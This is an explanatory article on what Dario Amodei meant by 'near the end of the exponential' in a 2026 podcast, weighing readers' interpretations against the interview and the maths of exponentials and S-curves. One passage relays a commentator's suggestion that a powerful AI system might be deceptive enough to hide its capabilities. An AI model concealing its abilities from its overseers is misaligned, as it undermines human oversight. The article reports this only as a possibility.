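# What Dario Amodei meant by "near the end of the exponential"

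## What did Amodei say in February 2026?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said "We are near the end of the exponential" in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel published the 142-minute episode, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), on 13 February 2026. It covers how AI models learn, how AI companies might turn a profit, regulation, and China. Amodei made the remark in the first few minutes without stopping to define it, and some listeners took it as a forecast that AI progress was about to slow down.

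Amodei has a doctorate in biophysics from Princeton, did postdoctoral research at Stanford's medical school, and later became vice president of research at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, according to a profile in EDRM's *Dario Amodei’s Essay on AI, ‘Machines of Loving Grace’* (2024). In 2021 he left with his sister Daniela and several colleagues to found Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He left partly because he thought OpenAI gave too little attention to safety, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*. In the same week as the Patel episode, Anthropic announced $30 billion of new funding at a valuation of $380 billion. Amodei's position matters when weighing his forecasts, because he sees models and data that outsiders do not, and he also gains if investors believe that very powerful AI is close.

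### The basic terms

Something grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period. If it doubles every year, it is about a thousand times its starting size after ten years. In theory this growth can continue forever, but in practice something usually stops it. A new kind of phone sells faster and faster while most people lack one, then slowly once nearly everyone has one. Plotted over time, the share of people who own the phone forms an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens towards a ceiling. The early part of an S-curve is very hard to tell from a true exponential, so two people can look at the same rising line and disagree about what comes next.

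The other terms concern how companies build and test AI models. Compute is the computing power that they use to train and run a model. Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict very large amounts of text and other data. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks, such as a mathematics problem or a piece of code, and the training procedure rewards success, which makes successful behaviour more likely. A benchmark is a standard test that researchers use to compare models.

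Compute is the clearest example of exponential growth in AI. Bengio and colleagues estimate that compute for the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, which would multiply it roughly 3,000 times in five years. Ability is harder to plot because it has no natural unit. In an earlier interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough* (2023), Amodei doubted that anyone could make a precise mathematical prediction of AI's effects and called the trend "a metaphorical exponential". So it is safer to read "the exponential" in 2026 as a fast, compounding rise in what models can do than as a line with an exact doubling time.

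### The opening exchange

Patel began the 2026 interview by asking what the biggest update had been in the three years since their earlier one. Amodei replied that "the exponential of the underlying technology" had gone about as he expected, give or take a year or two, although he was not sure he would have predicted the direction coding took. He was surprised by the "lack of public recognition of how close we are to the end of the ...". He found it "absolutely wild" that people inside and outside the AI world were still arguing over the same old political issues at such a moment.

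That complaint about public attention depends on a claim about how far AI has come, which Amodei had outlined a moment earlier. In Patel's transcript, he describes models progressing from the level of a smart high school student to that of a smart college student, and then to the beginnings of PhD-level and professional work. He said they had already gone beyond that in code.

In 2023, Amodei described a lower level of ability. When Patel asked what salary Claude would deserve as an Anthropic employee, he said it felt "like an intern in most areas", with a few areas where it was much better. He also forecast that in two or three years a model might pass for a generally well-educated person over an hour's conversation. Patel told him in 2026 that he had been right, but was dissatisfied because he had assumed that any system able to do this could also automate large parts of white-collar work,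 and it had not. Passing for an educated person in conversation implied less about a model's other abilities than it had seemed to, which is a reason for caution about the higher levels too.

School grades are a fair summary of the direction of progress, but they are also a poor guide to what a given model could do at a given time. They work reasonably well for people because someone who can do doctoral chemistry can nearly always do easier things too, but models do not develop in that order. Amodei said in 2023 that intelligence had turned out not to be a single spectrum, and in 2026 he called the frontier "a little bit uneven". Bengio and colleagues documented this unevenness in the same month as the interview. Leading models scored above 90% on undergraduate-level examinations in subjects from chemistry to law, and in 2025 some had reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical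 Olympiad. Yet a pop-up advertisement could still derail an AI agent, a model set up to carry out tasks on a computer by itself. In one study they cite, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday American culture and 12% of those about Ethiopian culture.

For code, Amodei set out finer rungs, because he thought people had misread his earlier predictions. From the weakest to the strongest, they are:

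1. AI writes 90% of the lines of code.
2. AI writes all of them.
3. AI does 90% of a software engineer's tasks from end to end, including setting up computing clusters, testing features and writing memos.
4. AI does all of today's software engineering tasks.
5. Demand for software engineers falls by 90%.

Patel pointed out that the number of lines written is a poor measure of productivity, since compilers have long written the low-level instructions that programmers once wrote by hand, and Amodei agreed. Eight or nine months earlier, Amodei had predicted that AI would reach the first rung in three to six months, and he said that this had happened at Anthropic and among many users of its models. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, calls the prediction "clearly wrong", largely because he overestimated how quickly people would adopt the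 tools. Both accounts can be right only if the prediction was about what the technology allowed at the most advanced firms rather than about the industry as a whole. Amodei next forecast that models would do the whole job of coding, including setting technical direction, in a year or two.

### The country of geniuses in a data center

At the top of the ladder stands what Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". During the interview Patel read out a prediction by Anthropic: by late 2026 or early 2027 there would be AI with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners, able to use the same computer interfaces as human workers. Amodei traced the description to an essay he had published in October 2024. There, Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, gives a definition with six parts:

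- The AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch.
- It has every tool that a person working remotely has, including text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet, and uses them more skilfully than the most capable humans.
- It can take on a task lasting hours, days or weeks and work through it alone, asking for clarification when it needs to, as a good employee would.
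- It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- Its owner can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate on one.

A model that beats professors in examinations but loses track of a week-long task halfway through does not meet this standard, and neither does one that excels only at mathematics and code. The large number of copies matters as much as the intelligence of each. Amodei repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), an essay he published a few weeks before the podcast, and asked readers to imagine 50 million people appearing somewhere in the world around 2027, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist.

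Amodei also uses the plainer name "powerful AI" for the same thing. He dislikes the more common term artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which usually means AI that equals or surpasses people at all or almost all mental work. Patel used the terms more or less interchangeably, and the difference matters little for following the interview.

### The odds and the dates

About twelve minutes in, Patel asked why Amodei thought such AI was one year away and not ten. Amodei began with the weaker claim, that a country of geniuses would arrive within ten years, and put the chance of that at 90%. He had given the idea that models improve steadily with scale about even odds when he first saw evidence for it in 2019.

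Amodei assigned about half of the other 10% to disasters that could delay everything by a decade, such as turmoil at several AI companies or an invasion of Taiwan that destroyed the factories making advanced chips. The other half was for a doubt about the technology itself. Training works best where a computer can check the answer, as it can with code, but nobody can quickly check a plan for a mission to Mars, a discovery on the scale of the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or a novel. Amodei said he already saw skills carrying over from tasks that can be checked to tasks that can't, and he was almost certain that this would be enough. If he is wrong for technical reasons, he expects the failure to be on tasks that are hard to check.

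Amodei gave the shorter forecast about half an hour later, in an exchange about video editing. Patel employs editors who spend months learning his tastes and his audience's. He asked in what year he would be as happy with an AI that had worked with him for six months as with a human who had done the same. Amodei tied his answer to the country of geniuses. He called it "a super safe bet" that all of this would happen within ten years, and now put the odds at "99%, 95%". He had a hunch that it would happen in one to two years, or maybe one to three, which he called "more like a 50/50 thing".

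One to three years from the broadcast is February 2027 to February 2029. Taken literally, Amodei's forecast was about a 50% chance of a country of geniuses by early 2029 and a 90% chance by early 2036. That is bold, but much less definite than "one year away".

His estimates are not all consistent. The ten-year figure rose from 90% to "99%, 95%" within half an hour without any new argument, and the first figure deserves more weight because he explained how he reached it. Soon after describing the one-to-three-year estimate as a coin toss, he said he had "very high conviction" that the technology would arrive within a few years. Later, in the slowest path to trillions of dollars in AI revenue that he found plausible, the country of geniuses arrived in 2028. The LessWrong commentary says he seemed very confident of 2028 and calls him overconfident, more so than Anthropic's own business decisions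 would suggest. A reader who saw only the "50/50" remark would have thought him less certain.

Fortune (2026) and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had already reported a one-to-two-year estimate in late January, when *The Adolescence of Technology* came out. The essay was more hedged than the coverage. Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be one to two years away, but could also be considerably further off. He was also firmer in conversation than he had been on paper in 2024. He told Patel that *Machines of Loving Grace* had said 2026, maybe 2027, but the 2024 essay says that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" and that it might take much longer. In June 2026, he restated the forecast conditionally in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that a country of geniuses was likely if the scaling laws, the measured regularities that link a model's performance to its compute and data,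 held for "only a year or two longer".

"I don't believe we're basically at AGI," Amodei said. He was responding to Patel's remark that people sometimes talk as though AGI were basically here already and only slow adoption were hiding it. Amodei said that if a country of geniuses existed, everyone in the room and everyone in Washington would know it, and added, "We don't have that now." The LessWrong commentary agrees that people would normally notice, but says a laboratory might build such a system and keep it secret, or the system might be capable and deceptive enough to hide what it could do.

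## How did readers take the phrase?

Some readers thought the remark meant that AI progress was about to slow. Others thought it meant that models were about to match the best human experts, and a few thought it meant a sudden, steep rise. The slowdown reading came mostly from small sites and automated summaries, some of which had little more than the episode's title to work from.

There is little sign that major news outlets took the phrase to mean that AI would slow down. Fortune covered the interview the next day without mentioning the phrase. Its article, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026), was about why Anthropic commits less to data centers than some rivals do, even though Amodei expects a country of geniuses within one or two years. He answered that large revenues might come a year or two after the technology, or at a stretch five, and that a company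 that bought a trillion dollars of compute a year too early would go bankrupt. The article showed that he was fairly sure of the technology but unsure of the sales, and nothing in it suggested that AI itself would slow down.

### A forecast of slowdown

The interpretation based on the least evidence comes from a news item about a link on Hacker News, a forum where programmers share and discuss articles. Someone posted Patel's episode there on 13 February. AIToolly's *Dario Amodei Suggests 'Near the End of the Exponential' Era for AI* says the remark "implies a deceleration" and might signal "a transition to more linear growth". AIToolly told its readers that the original content consisted only of the word "Comments", so its whole analysis is based on the link's headline.

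In *Dario Amodei on AI Scaling, Economic Diffusion, and the End of Exponential Growth*, a summary on the site FeedBagel, danielmorozoff wrote that Amodei suggested "we're approaching the end of exponential growth in AI capabilities". The rest of the summary follows the blurb on the Dwarkesh Podcast website almost item by item, from scaling and the spread of AI through the economy to regulation and competition with China. But it leaves out the blurb's opening sentence, which explains the alarming title by saying that Amodei believes a country of geniuses is just a few years away.

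Access to the conversation itself did not always help readers interpret the phrase. Video Highlight's summary of Patel's episode correctly records the climb from high school level to PhD-level work. It then says Amodei is surprised that the public does not see how close we are to "reaching the limits of exponential growth in AI capabilities". Amodei had said "the end of the exponential", and the summary's word "limits" settles a question that his words left open.

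AI CERTs, which sells professional certifications, turned the phrase into a warning to investors about an "Exponential End". Its article puts diminishing returns on several reasoning tasks next to Amodei's point that a one-year slip in revenue could bankrupt a company, but these are separate worries. Ma's report shows that Amodei's point was about buying data centers before the customers arrive, a risk that would remain even if models kept improving exactly as he expects.

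Dev Patnaik, the chief executive of the consultancy Jump Associates, gave the most considered version of the slowdown reading. In the firm's *Dario Amodei and The Challenge of Future Focused Leadership*, he quotes Amodei's sentence about the lack of public recognition and concludes that Amodei is surprised by "the lack of preparation for that slowdown". Patnaik reasons that compute becomes scarce and expensive, the supply of data grows more slowly, and each further gain takes disproportionately more effort.

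Patnaik's argument has some merit. Zvi Mowshowitz's LessWrong commentary, *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, says Amodei told Patel that returns to compute diminish once a company spends something like $50 billion a year. But a smaller return on each extra dollar does not slow progress while spending is multiplying. Patnaik also does not address Amodei's statement in the same interview that reinforcement learning was now improving models as steadily as pre-training had.

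Patnaik found the remark more believable because Amodei had more reason than most to insist that the boom would continue. Ray Data Co, a consultancy, made a similar point in its notes on Patel's interview, calling the headline the opposite of what Anthropic's incentives would predict. That reasoning holds if Amodei was forecasting a slowdown, because people seldom invent admissions that hurt them. But if he meant that human-level AI was close, the remark served Anthropic's interests and should be trusted less. One reader of The VC Corner, an investment newsletter, dismissed the talk of AGI as marketing "to validate their valuations".

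### An arrival at human level

Writers who had followed the whole interview tended to deny that the phrase meant a slowdown. The earliest example is gu-log's *Anthropic's CEO Declares* (2026), a blog post published on the day of the episode with a running commentary signed "Clawd". Clawd wrote that the phrase "sounds like bad news" but that Amodei "isn't saying growth is stopping". The post compares AI to a student whose marks have climbed from 30 to 60 to 80 and who expects 95 soon.

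The comparison is good, but it can mislead. Marks flatten near 100 because the examination has no harder questions, even though the student may be learning as fast as ever. Clawd also calls human intelligence a "ceiling" that the curve is about to hit, which suggests that models would stop there. But Amodei defines a country of geniuses as more capable than the best humans in most fields, so he cannot have thought of human ability as a ceiling.

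*Anthropic's CEO Says We're Near "the End of the Exponential"*, an article from SmarterX, the company behind The Artificial Intelligence Show, takes "end" to mean the opposite of slowing. It says AI is entering an endgame in which models saturate every benchmark pegged to human ability, meaning they score so close to the maximum that the tests no longer separate better models from worse ones. On this account, human performance stops being a useful measure of AI.

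The site Stellar Moments, summarizing Patel's episode, wrote that the exponential is ending "not because progress is slowing" but because models are about to reach the level of human experts in most cognitive domains. The study notes in snowan's *Dario Amodei* (2026), dated 22 February, define the end as the threshold where AI surpasses human ability at every cognitive task. SmarterX likewise wrote of AI that outperforms any human at any cognitive task. These last two readings correctly avoid taking the phrase to mean a slowdown, but they are stronger than Amodei's written definition, which covers only *most* relevant fields.

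Many of them explicitly ruled out a slowdown, which suggests that they expected readers to interpret the phrase that way. Mowshowitz did not address that reading. He went through the interview point by point for an audience that follows AI closely, and he introduced the passage on dates by asking why Amodei thinks we are at the end of the exponential "rather than ten years away". He took the phrase as a statement about when human-level AI would arrive, with a later arrival as the alternative. He also remarked dryly that the goalposts have moved, since people now speak of human-level AI in ten years as if that were a long time.

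Mowshowitz had many complaints, most of them the opposite of Patnaik's. He thought Amodei was too modest about what AI was already doing. Amodei estimated that coding models gave an overall speed-up of 15 to 20%, up from 5% six months earlier. Mowshowitz did not believe the number was that small and put his own gain at more than 500%, though he allowed that this reflected his particular skills. He expected that people would automate most of the tasks in white-collar digital work if they had ten years to adapt to the models that existed in February 2026. He also argued that Amodei's forecasts of AI's effects were far too mild given his forecasts of its abilities.

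His other main objection was that the two men hardly discussed alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and that they played down the risk of catastrophe. If the end of the exponential means the arrival of systems more capable than any person, an obvious next question is whether anyone can control them. That question would be much less pressing if Amodei had been announcing a plateau.

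### A steep rise

A few readers went further and took the phrase to mean that a sudden jump was coming. According to Founderboat's *Dario Amodei CEO Anthropic* (2026), Amodei believes we are "hurtling toward a definitive intelligence singularity", meaning a point after which AI changes things so fast that nobody can predict what follows. Another reader of The VC Corner thought the phrase sounded like a slowdown, but that in practice it felt like "standing at the base of a vertical wall".

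An exponential curve never becomes a vertical wall, and where it seems to shoot upwards depends on how the axes are drawn. But the impression of a sudden rise has some basis, because when something doubles every year, each doubling adds about as much as all the earlier ones put together. Suppose human-level ability is 100 on some scale and AI doubles each year until it gets there. Three years before the end it stands at only 12.5, and one year before at 50. Someone watching would see most of the climb in the last stretch, although the rate of growth had never changed. Ability has no such scale, so this shows only how "near the end" and "steep rise" can describe the same curve. Founderboat's singularity is a larger claim, and it is hard to reconcile with Ray Data Co's notes, in which Amodei describes a smooth build-up, with productivity gains of 10% growing to 20%, then 25%, then 40%.

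Chinese-language accounts translated "end" with different nouns. 宝玉 (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei 访谈*, published a long digest on 15 February under a title that translates as "We are approaching the end point of the exponential". His word, 终点, also means a finish line or the last stop on a railway, so it suggests a destination more readily than the English does. But he removes most of the doubt in his first section heading, where he writes that scaling is continuing and has only changed its form. lzwjava's *AI的指数级终结与未来风险*, an AI-generated answer to a question about the podcast, reports Amodei as saying that we are near the 尾声, or closing stage, of the exponential phase of explosive growth in capability. Amodei did not mention a phase, and adding the word naturally suggests a slowdown, since one phase gives way to another. Yet the same answer also reports his forecast of a country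 of geniuses, without trying to reconcile the two.

### Why the words mislead

On Hacker News, one commenter asked whether "the end of the exponential" was an established expression. It isn't, and the commenter found it odd because an exponential has no singularity, a point where a quantity becomes infinite or undefined. The quantity 1/(10 − *t*) does have one, since it grows without limit as *t* approaches 10. The commenter thought the words sounded like the end of the exponential *part* of a sigmoid, or S-curve, "but that's obviously not what he means".

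The meaning was less obvious to others in the thread. One guessed that language models had already left the exponential stretch and were improving linearly. Another pointed out that airliners got faster quickly and then stopped, and that epidemics look exponential until they run short of people to infect. Readers who think this way take "the end of the exponential" to mean the point where exponential growth stops. They are right that such growth generally stops, but Amodei was probably talking about something else.

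Even the slowdown reading covers a wide range of outcomes. A commenter in a later copy of the Hacker News thread, who said they hadn't watched the video, noted that the end of exponential growth means that the yearly percentage falls, not that growth stops. A quantity that goes from 100 to 200, 300 and 400 rises by the same amount each year, while its growth rate drops from 100% to 50% and then to 33%. AIToolly's "more linear growth" would look like this. Another commenter imagined a ceiling on usefulness, where AI solves all the useful problems and has nothing left to do, but rejected the idea, citing the physicist David Deutsch's argument that knowledge has no upper bound and that solved problems lead to better ones.

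A few weeks earlier, Anthropic's president, Dario's sister Daniela Amodei, had used the word in its ordinary sense. She told CNBC in January 2026 that "the exponential continues until it doesn't". The Decoder's *Anthropic President Daniela Amodei says "the exponential continues until it doesn't"* reports that she was quoting her colleagues, who had thought every year that the pace could not possibly last and had been wrong each time, though she said this was no guarantee. In her sentence, the exponential ends when progress falls behind that pace. Anyone who remembered it in February could reasonably have thought her brother was announcing that this had happened. Most of those who followed the full conversation concluded that he meant a climb with human-level AI at the top.

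Patel then made the ambiguous words the title of the episode, and a title spreads much further than an interview. The subtitle was "That's why I'm sending this message of urgency", and the first line of the description mentioned the country of geniuses. Both would have helped clarify the phrase, but people who copied the headline left them out. Some found the ambiguity useful. Ray Data Co proposed in its notes using the line "for either direction" in a newsletter, either as proof that even Anthropic admits scaling is finite or with the question "The end of what, exactly?" The podcaster Emily Laird also used both readings. In the blurb for her episode *Long Live the Exponential*, she took the line to mean "you are not paying attention", which is close to Amodei's actual complaint, and then turned to how expensive it has become to improve models by making them bigger.

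By June critics were attacking Amodei for claiming that growth *was* exponential. *AI指數級成長？* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese report that draws on Mashable, counted six uses of the word in Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. It contrasted them with Anthropic's documentation for its model Fable 5, in which the company wrote that it had not seen AI itself cause a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. That finding does not contradict Amodei, because steady doubling is already exponential growth. 林 had taken "exponential" to mean the stronger claim that growth keeps speeding up because AI is improving AI.

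## Which meaning of "end" fits the rest of the interview?

People who read the phrase differently were disagreeing about the shape of a curve. It could mean any of these:

- The curve bends. AI ability stops growing exponentially and follows an S-curve towards a ceiling.
- The curve reaches a level that matters, the ability of top human experts, and keeps rising.
- The curve enters its steepest stretch, and ability shoots up.

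"End" fits the rest of the interview best if it means reaching the level of human experts. Amodei directly contradicts the idea of a bend in the curve, and he supports only a mild version of the idea of a steep stretch. Exponentials lack some of the features that people see in them, so this section explains how the curves behave before turning to what he said.

### Exponentials and S-curves

In exponential growth, the increase is always proportional to the current size. The general formula is

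x(t) = x₀ · e^(rt)

where x₀ is the starting amount, t is the time, r is the growth rate and e is a constant, about 2.718. The rate r stays the same however large x becomes, and so does the doubling time, which is about 0.693 divided by r.

The simplest S-curve, the logistic, has a ceiling, M:

x(t) = M / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here t₀ is the time at which the curve is halfway to the ceiling. As Modis (2012) explains in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, the speed of growth is proportional both to the growth already accomplished and to the growth that remains, so x increases at a speed of r · x · (1 − x/M). While x is tiny, the bracket is almost exactly 1 and the curve is practically an exponential. At 10% of the ceiling, the bracket is 0.9, so a growth rate that started at 50% a year has fallen to 45%.

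The table compares a logistic curve with the exponential that it follows at the start.

| Height of the S-curve, as a share of its ceiling | Growth rate, as a share of the initial rate | How much higher the exponential is |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 1% |
| 10% | 90% | 11% |
| 25% | 75% | 33% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 10% | 900% |

Modis thinks most people would accept a gap of 15%, which appears at 13% of the ceiling, as a clear sign that the two curves have diverged. That may be true of clean data, but measurements of AI are noisy. One of the best-known comes from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, which estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of software task, measured by how long a professional needs for it, that the model completes half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR typically timed about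 four human attempts at each task, and that for 29% of the tasks it had no valid timings and used an expert's figure instead. Nobody could reliably detect an 11% gap in data like that.

So the idea of a bend was reasonable in February 2026. Four days before Patel's episode came out, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's figures for 15 leading models. Its midpoint, after which growth slows, fell on 6 June 2025, eight months earlier. The S-curve's average squared error was about 27, against about 340 for METR's exponential. But that comparison favours the S-curve, because Ge and colleagues chose it to minimise this error, which depends mostly on the newest models with the longest horizons. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, which gives early models as much weight as late ones. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the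 two fits were not directly comparable, and that data alone could not rule out either shape.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recounts how the next model broke away from their curve. The essay accepts that every exponential bends eventually, and objects only to assuming that it will bend just when someone is analysing it. For a process that nobody understands, it suggests expecting a trend to last about as long again as it already has. Counting from 2019, that gives AI roughly another seven years, with a 22% chance that the trend breaks within two. This rule is for cases where one knows nothing else, and people know quite a lot about AI. Still, a 22% chance is large enough that a sensible person could have expected a bend within the period in which Amodei expects a country of geniuses.

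Forecasters who fit S-curves also have to guess the ceiling, and they often guess too low. In 2012 Modis wrote that internet use in the United States had reached its ceiling, at 72% of the population. Use has since risen well past that.

A long exponential can also consist of several S-curves. Ge and colleagues proposed that a model's ability is the product of its base model's strength and its skill at reasoning step by step, each of which follows its own S-curve. They proved that a product of staggered S-curves keeps growing roughly exponentially, at a falling rate, until the last one flattens. Astral Codex Ten describes a similar pattern in the airspeed record, where three or four generations of engine each improved, reached a limit and were replaced by a better one. The record stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because nobody had enough reason to build the next generation. When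 gains from one technique level off, that is therefore only weak evidence that overall progress is about to do the same, though it will if new techniques stop arriving.

### No point where the curve turns steep

If something starts at 1 and doubles every year for ten years, it reaches 1,024, and the last year accounts for about half of the increase (512 of 1,023).

In year five the quantity went from 16 to 32, which was also about half of the climb up to then, so year ten was not special. Anyone watching would have felt every year that the curve had just taken off.

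Modis made this point in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) against the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who had written that technology was approaching the "knee" of an exponential, where growth becomes explosive. Modis drew the same exponential four times, stretching the vertical axis more each time, and the apparent knee moved from time 70 to time 7. On a logarithmic axis, where each step up multiplies the quantity by a fixed factor, an exponential is a straight line with no knee.

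A true exponential keeps getting steeper, so it has no steepest stretch and no particular point where it turns upwards. This is a problem for anyone who takes "the end of the exponential" to mean such a point. An S-curve does have a steepest point, at half its ceiling, but it begins to level off there, so someone who says that AI is on the steepest stretch of an S-curve is forecasting a slowdown.

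Modis did allow one sensible use of the word "knee", for the moment when something still growing exponentially starts to have a serious impact on society. That moment depends on what people care about and how high the curve has to go before it affects them, so no one can find it from the shape of the curve.

### A flat score and a rising ability

Test scores can give a false impression of a bend, for the same reason that a student's marks flatten near 100. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, model the relationship between score and ability like this:

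score = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-curve from 0% to 100%. A model scores 50% when its ability equals the test's difficulty. In the invented example below, ability rises by 1 every year, the slope is 1, and the two tests have difficulties of 5 and 9.

| Year | Ability | Score on the easier test | Score on the harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 12% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 4 | 27% | 0.7% |
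| 3 | 5 | 50% | 2% |
| 4 | 6 | 73% | 5% |
| 5 | 7 | 88% | 12% |
| 6 | 8 | 95% | 27% |
| 7 | 9 | 98% | 50% |

In the last year, the score on the easier test rises by 3 points and the score on the harder one by 23. A researcher who had only the easier test would conclude that progress had nearly stopped.

This also matters for SmarterX's version of the arrival reading, which tied the "end" to the saturation of benchmarks pegged to human ability. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) points out that a human-level score does not mean a test is saturated, because models may still differ above that level. AI could match human experts while some tests remained useful, or saturate a test that never measured expertise well.

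Ability in the table rises in a straight line, while Amodei speaks of an exponential, but both can describe the same progress. Ho and colleagues, from the research group Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, found that the ability of leading models rose by a steady 0.55 units a year on their scale. When they converted those units into METR's time horizons, the horizons grew about 7.6 times a year, because adding a fixed amount on their scale multiplies the time horizon.

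The choice of scale also affects which steps count as equal. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results and found that it is much easier for AI to go from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Whether progress "bends" can therefore depend on the scale. Amodei never gave a scale for his exponential, so we can't determine what he meant from the mathematics. The best evidence is what he said in the rest of the conversation.

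### "Will continue as it has before"

The clearest evidence comes nearly two hours in, during a discussion of China. Patel asked why the United States and China shouldn't both have a country of geniuses. He then said his questions in 2023 had aged badly, because he had kept assuming that a decisive moment was two or three years away, and instead progress had continued.

In Patel's transcript, Amodei begins his answer with "Just to be precise about it" and says that the exponential of the underlying technology "will continue as it has before". He says the models will keep getting smarter even when they reach a country of geniuses. He adds that companies, individuals and countries will reach "certain distinguished points on the exponential" at different times.

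That is very hard to reconcile with a slowdown. Amodei used the same words, "the exponential of the underlying technology", in his first answer of the interview and in this one, which suggests that "the end of the exponential" refers to the same curve. He also rules out growth that flattens at human level, saying that models keep improving beyond it. The passage on China deserves more weight than the opening remark because in it he was trying to be exact about the technology, whereas in the opening he was complaining about what people choose to argue about.

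He was slightly less definite when he said "I think you can continue to make the model smarter", which is a claim about what is possible. He also wondered whether extra intelligence would remain as valuable, but that doesn't imply he doubted it would increase.

Amodei also used ordinary words for a slowdown elsewhere in the interview. He guessed that Anthropic's revenue curve "bends somewhat this year", and he described a future in which spending on training has "leveled out". He said nothing like this about the models' abilities.

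His forecast is another reason to doubt the slowdown reading, because it depended on continued growth. Axios quoted the condition "If the exponential [progress] continues" from his January essay. A slowdown in early 2026 would have been a reason to push his dates back, yet he gave Patel much the same ones.

The "distinguished points" help explain how some points on an exponential curve can be important even though nothing in the curve's shape sets them apart. Amodei gave two examples. AI might become so capable that nobody could be sure nuclear deterrence still worked, or it might let one country see into every computer system, unless the other side had an equivalent defence. He did not know whether to expect one critical moment, a few, or a longer critical window. Each of these points matters because of something outside the curve, such as how submarines hide or how banks protect their computers,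 so growth could be steady before and after it.

Matching the best human experts would be a point of the same kind. The world relies on a limited number of such people, and it would change a great deal if anyone could run millions of equivalents. Amodei did not explicitly call the country of geniuses a distinguished point, so connecting it with "the end of the exponential" is an inference, though a fairly safe one given how he and Patel used the phrase earlier.

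### One year away, and not ten

Patel described Amodei as saying "we're hitting the end of the exponential", and contrasted this with the view of somebody who sees steady progress since 2012 and expects a human-like agent by 2035. He then asked Amodei why he thought "it's one year away and not ten years away".

Patel compares Amodei with someone who expects a human-like agent by 2035. Both people expect human-like AI and disagree only about the date. "It" can't sensibly refer to a slowdown, because the person with the 2035 date isn't forecasting one. Had Patel taken the phrase to mean a slowdown, he would have contrasted Amodei with someone who expected growth to continue.

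Amodei did not object to how Patel had used his phrase and immediately began discussing the chance of a country of geniuses within ten years. This suggests that he accepted Patel's usage. People sometimes let a loose paraphrase pass in conversation, but Amodei corrected Patel repeatedly in this interview. When Patel suggested that Amodei's views were compatible with being ten years away from trillions of dollars of value, he replied, "That's just not my view." When Patel proposed that Anthropic expected a profit because it was systematically buying too little compute, he began, "No, no, no."

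Near the end of the interview, Patel asked what a future historian of this period would be most likely to miss. Amodei said that at every moment of the exponential, the outside world had failed to understand it. If "we're one year or two years away from it happening", he said, the average person on the street has no idea. He had made the same complaint about the same people at the start, when he was amazed that they did not recognise how close "the end of the exponential" was. Here, the thing that is close is something that will *happen*, on a timescale that matches his forecast for the country of geniuses.

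He described AI progress in similar terms six days after the episode, at an AI summit in India. Business Today (2026) quotes him as saying that AI had been on an exponential for ten years and that "we are now well advanced on that curve". In the same speech, he warned that systems able to outperform humans at most tasks might be only years away. "Well advanced" makes sense only if the curve ends or he had some destination on it in mind.

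### How steep is "relatively steep"?

People who expected a sudden jump could point to what Amodei had said a few weeks earlier. Fortune reports that at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, he said people would be surprised at "how the exponential turns upward" after looking very slow at first. An exponential curve has this shape on an ordinary graph.

Amodei was more careful with Patel, who had asked why no AI company was pulling away from its rivals if AI was making its programmers so much more productive. Amodei replied that the advantage was real but growing gradually. He said his theme was "soft, smooth exponentials, although the exponentials are relatively steep". He expects very fast change, with each stage following from the last without a break.

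Early in the interview, Amodei had already made fun of the idea of a sudden leap. He described one extreme in which AI takes forever to spread through the economy, and another in which AI starts improving itself and "so many nanoseconds" later humanity is building Dyson spheres, vast structures that capture a star's energy. He said he was caricaturing the second view, and placed himself in a "middle world where things are extremely fast, but not instant".

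In a stronger version of the steep-rise idea, the growth rate itself increases. For a literal singularity, the doubling time would have to shrink to zero. In a Princeton CITP blog post, *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten wrote that he knew of no theoretical reason to expect this of machine intelligence, and that virtually nothing in nature or human society grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano disagreed in a comment, pointing out that the human population's annual growth rate had risen from 0.001% to 0.01%, then to 0.1% and then to 1%. He did not think such acceleration could go on forever either, but growth can evidently speed up for a long time without becoming infinite.

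Amodei does expect some acceleration of this kind, since he thinks AI tools are making AI research faster and will do so increasingly. The effect is modest at the sizes he mentioned. Suppose that ability doubles every 12 months and that AI makes the whole research process 40% faster, the largest figure in his description of the snowball effect. The next doubling would then take about eight and a half months. The curve would be noticeably steeper, and the difference would be large over several years, but there would be no sudden jump. People who took the phrase to mean a steep rise were right that Amodei expects the next few years to feel very fast, though some of them added the idea of a sudden break themselves.

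### A curve that goes on has no end

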